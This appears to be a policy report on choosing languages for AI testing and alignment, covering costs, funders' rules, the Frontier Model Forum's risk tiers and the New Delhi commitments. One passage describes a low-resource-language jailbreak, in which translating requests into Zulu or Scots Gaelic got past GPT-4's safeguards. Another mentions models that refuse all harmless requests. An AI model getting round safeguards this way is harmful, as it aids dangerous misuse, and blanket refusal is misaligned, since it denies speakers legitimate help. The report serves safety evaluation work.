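Some claims don't depend on how many people speak a language. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a person charged with a crime has the right to a free interpreter if they don't understand the language of the court. A government that replaced interpreters with AI could not excuse a bad translation because few people speak the defendant's language. Communities may also refuse to take part. If a company trained on Te Hiku Media's recordings without permission, M might rise, but the people who made the recordings would object.

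Finally, M can rise while inequality grows. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, therefore adds a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if a technology works equally well in every language and approaches 1 if it works in only one. However, a developer could lower the coefficient by making the model worse in English.

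### What one language costs

The recordings are the easiest part to price. For each language, African Next Voices recorded an average of 500 hours for about $122,000. The estimate below adds a safety test of 2,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and assumes speakers earn $20 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hours of speech | African Next Voices' average | $122,000 |
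| Writing and reviewing 2,000 requests | 40 minutes each | $27,000 |
| Checking one model's answers | Two speakers, 3 minutes each per answer | $4,000 |
| Total | | $153,000 |

Because Bhojpuri has so many speakers, this would be about 0.3 cents per speaker, compared with 2 cents for Santali and about 40 cents for Icelandic.

The real cost could be several times higher. As much speech as Te Hiku used for Māori would cost $1.2 million at the same average rate. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the model, collecting written text and managing the test.

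At $150,000 each, 100 languages would cost $15 million. At the New Delhi summit, Smith and Crampton (2026), in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, said that Microsoft was on pace to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to the Global South. The language work would cost 0.03% of that. Finding people would probably be harder than finding money, as AI4Bharat discovered when it looked for partners who could record Dogri and Santali.

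### Four rules in use

Few funders or developers calculate anything like M. They mostly follow one of these rules, or a mixture:

| Rule | Who follows it | A language it favours | A language it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | AI companies | Japanese | Javanese |
| Legal status | India, Spain | Basque | Bhojpuri |
| Risk | Security testers | Any that attackers might use | One with few known threats |
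| A minimum standard for all | Mostly a proposal | The worst served | None in principle |

Choosing the next language by market size pays for itself, but it favors languages with wealthier speakers over those with greater need. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did. Their data covered academic work, but companies have even more reason to follow money. Data on current users can also understate demand, because people seldom use a chatbot in a language it handles badly.

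Legal status gives speakers a government they can hold responsible. Its weakness is that the lists themselves may be arbitrary, as India's is.

A minimum standard would protect speakers whom the other rules overlook, but it could backfire if it were expensive to meet. A company that had to pass a safety test before offering Santali might block the language instead. It would be cheaper to require only that companies tell users which languages they have tested. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) calls for regulators to require this kind of openness, and notes that developers don't usually list the languages a model supports.

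### Tiers based on risk

The most detailed recent proposal for choosing by risk comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026, covers tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It suggests three tiers:

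| Tier | Languages | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A high-priority set | Full |
| 2 | Additional languages | Basic |
| 3 | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor, plus targeted research |

Developers would choose the first tier by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available. The Forum doesn't name the languages, say how many belong in each tier or define the safety floor. Counting available resources favours languages that already have plenty of tests.

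The Frontier Model Forum recommends covering more languages for attempts to get round a model's safeguards, because an attacker can use any language. This is a good reason not to use an average like M for security. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in 49 languages and 50% in one other, its average is 98%, but an attacker can choose the weak language, even without speaking it. Lucas and colleagues cite an experiment in which machine translation into Zulu or Scots Gaelic raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-4 from under 1% to over 50%. GPT-4 is now old, but the same reasoning applies to any model with a weak language.

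These tests would cost much more than the one priced above. The Forum wants the test writers to have both native fluency and expertise in the weapon or cyber risk. Testers also need to know what a person could already find by searching the web in that language, since a model adds danger only if it provides more than that. Export controls may limit who can see the questions.

Choosing languages by risk also serves a different purpose from choosing them by need. A company might thoroughly test how its model handles weapons questions in Santali, and the model might still give Santali speakers poor medical advice.

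### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit of governments and AI companies. They are voluntary promises to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI and to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations".

Under the second promise, companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in underrepresented languages and cultures, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The companies can still choose their own tools and methods.

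The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, names 11 participants. Seven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket). None is Chinese. The list may be incomplete, since the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that Vaishnaw called 12 leaders to the stage.

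The announcement gave no schedule, measure of success or system of oversight. The Asia Group reports that companies should publish the usage statistics by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but mentions no deadline for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary system that grew out of the G7. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* accepts reports at any time and publishes them. Reports received by 1 September 2026 feed into its next review.

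It is hard to say whether companies have kept the promise, because almost any new test in another language would satisfy it. Anthropic's safety results for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months after the summit, covered more languages than its earlier results for Claude Opus 4.1, but all seven are major languages, and the promise was about underrepresented ones. The results also don't show that the promise caused the wider coverage.

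The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* warns that without formal monitoring, summit promises may be little more than a performance. A stronger promise would name the languages, set a deadline and require companies to publish the results.

### The case for independent, local tests

Bhatia and colleagues think outsiders should do much of the testing. Companies can choose which problems to fix and which results to publish, and programs that give researchers access to models let the company choose who tests them. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test models in good faith, as some software companies do for people who look for security flaws. They also want companies to regularly publish their own detailed results and tell communities what they have fixed.

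One argument is that tests should fit a particular use as well as a language. A clinic that plans to give reproductive health advice in Tagalog learns little from a general Tagalog test. It needs questions that reflect what Filipino patients ask and what they find hard to discuss. Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers, is an example of this approach. The workers described the words people use and how long they like answers to be.

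Scores on locally written tests, like those on IndQA, are hard to compare between languages, so a company could blame a low Santali score on harder questions. Testers could add a smaller set of carefully translated questions for comparison.

The Frontier Model Forum also favours tests written by native speakers, but wants to keep the most dangerous questions secret. Testers can still publish the scores without the questions. Deciding who counts as independent is harder. The Forum sees national AI safety institutes as natural partners. That may work for Japanese, but a state institute would be a poor judge of safety for a minority whose speech the state monitors.

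### Whether added alignment training is enough

Choosing a language for testing achieves little if developers can't fix the problems they find. Lucas and colleagues, who reviewed 207 studies, argue that alignment training alone cannot fix them in low-resource languages. Reward models, the programs that score answers during training, picked the better of two answers 49% to 50% of the time in those languages, no better than guessing, and a model can't learn from random scores. Lucas and colleagues therefore want developers to build safety into pretraining and let communities define harms such as caste insults.

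The evidence for moving safety into pretraining is weaker than they suggest. They credit one such method with reducing harmful answers by 78% to 89%, but that figure comes from the 2024 Aya project, whose developers added the safety examples after pretraining, while teaching the model to follow instructions. The result therefore supports more multilingual alignment training.

Lucas and colleagues' own experiment points the same way. They tested 20 programs that detect harmful content on standard American English and 50 other dialects. At first the programs were right 82.8% of the time in standard English and 67.1% on average in the dialects. Training on dialect examples cut this average gap from 15.7 points to 0.2 or less. Lucas and colleagues stress that the programs still missed harmful content 5.6 to 6.4 points more often in six dialects. That remaining difference supports the word "alone"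 in their claim, but later training closed most of the average gap. English dialects share far more text with standard English than Hausa does, so the same training might achieve less in Hausa.

Their paper also says that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese, but the source is a 2024 study that predates GPT-5. They acknowledge that their main figures come largely from that one study and need repeating.

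Their measurement proposal does not depend on any of this. For each language, they would report how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests. The refusal rate would reveal a model that seems safe in Hausa only because it refuses everything. They would also publish each language's gap with English and the largest of those gaps.

Testers would choose at least two languages from each of the six classes defined by Joshi and colleagues, for a total of about 20 to 25. This would include languages with almost no digital text, which companies and governments rarely pick. The sample would give some idea of how models perform in thousands of untested languages, as long as developers did not train specifically for the sampled ones. Testers could reduce that risk by changing some of the languages each year.
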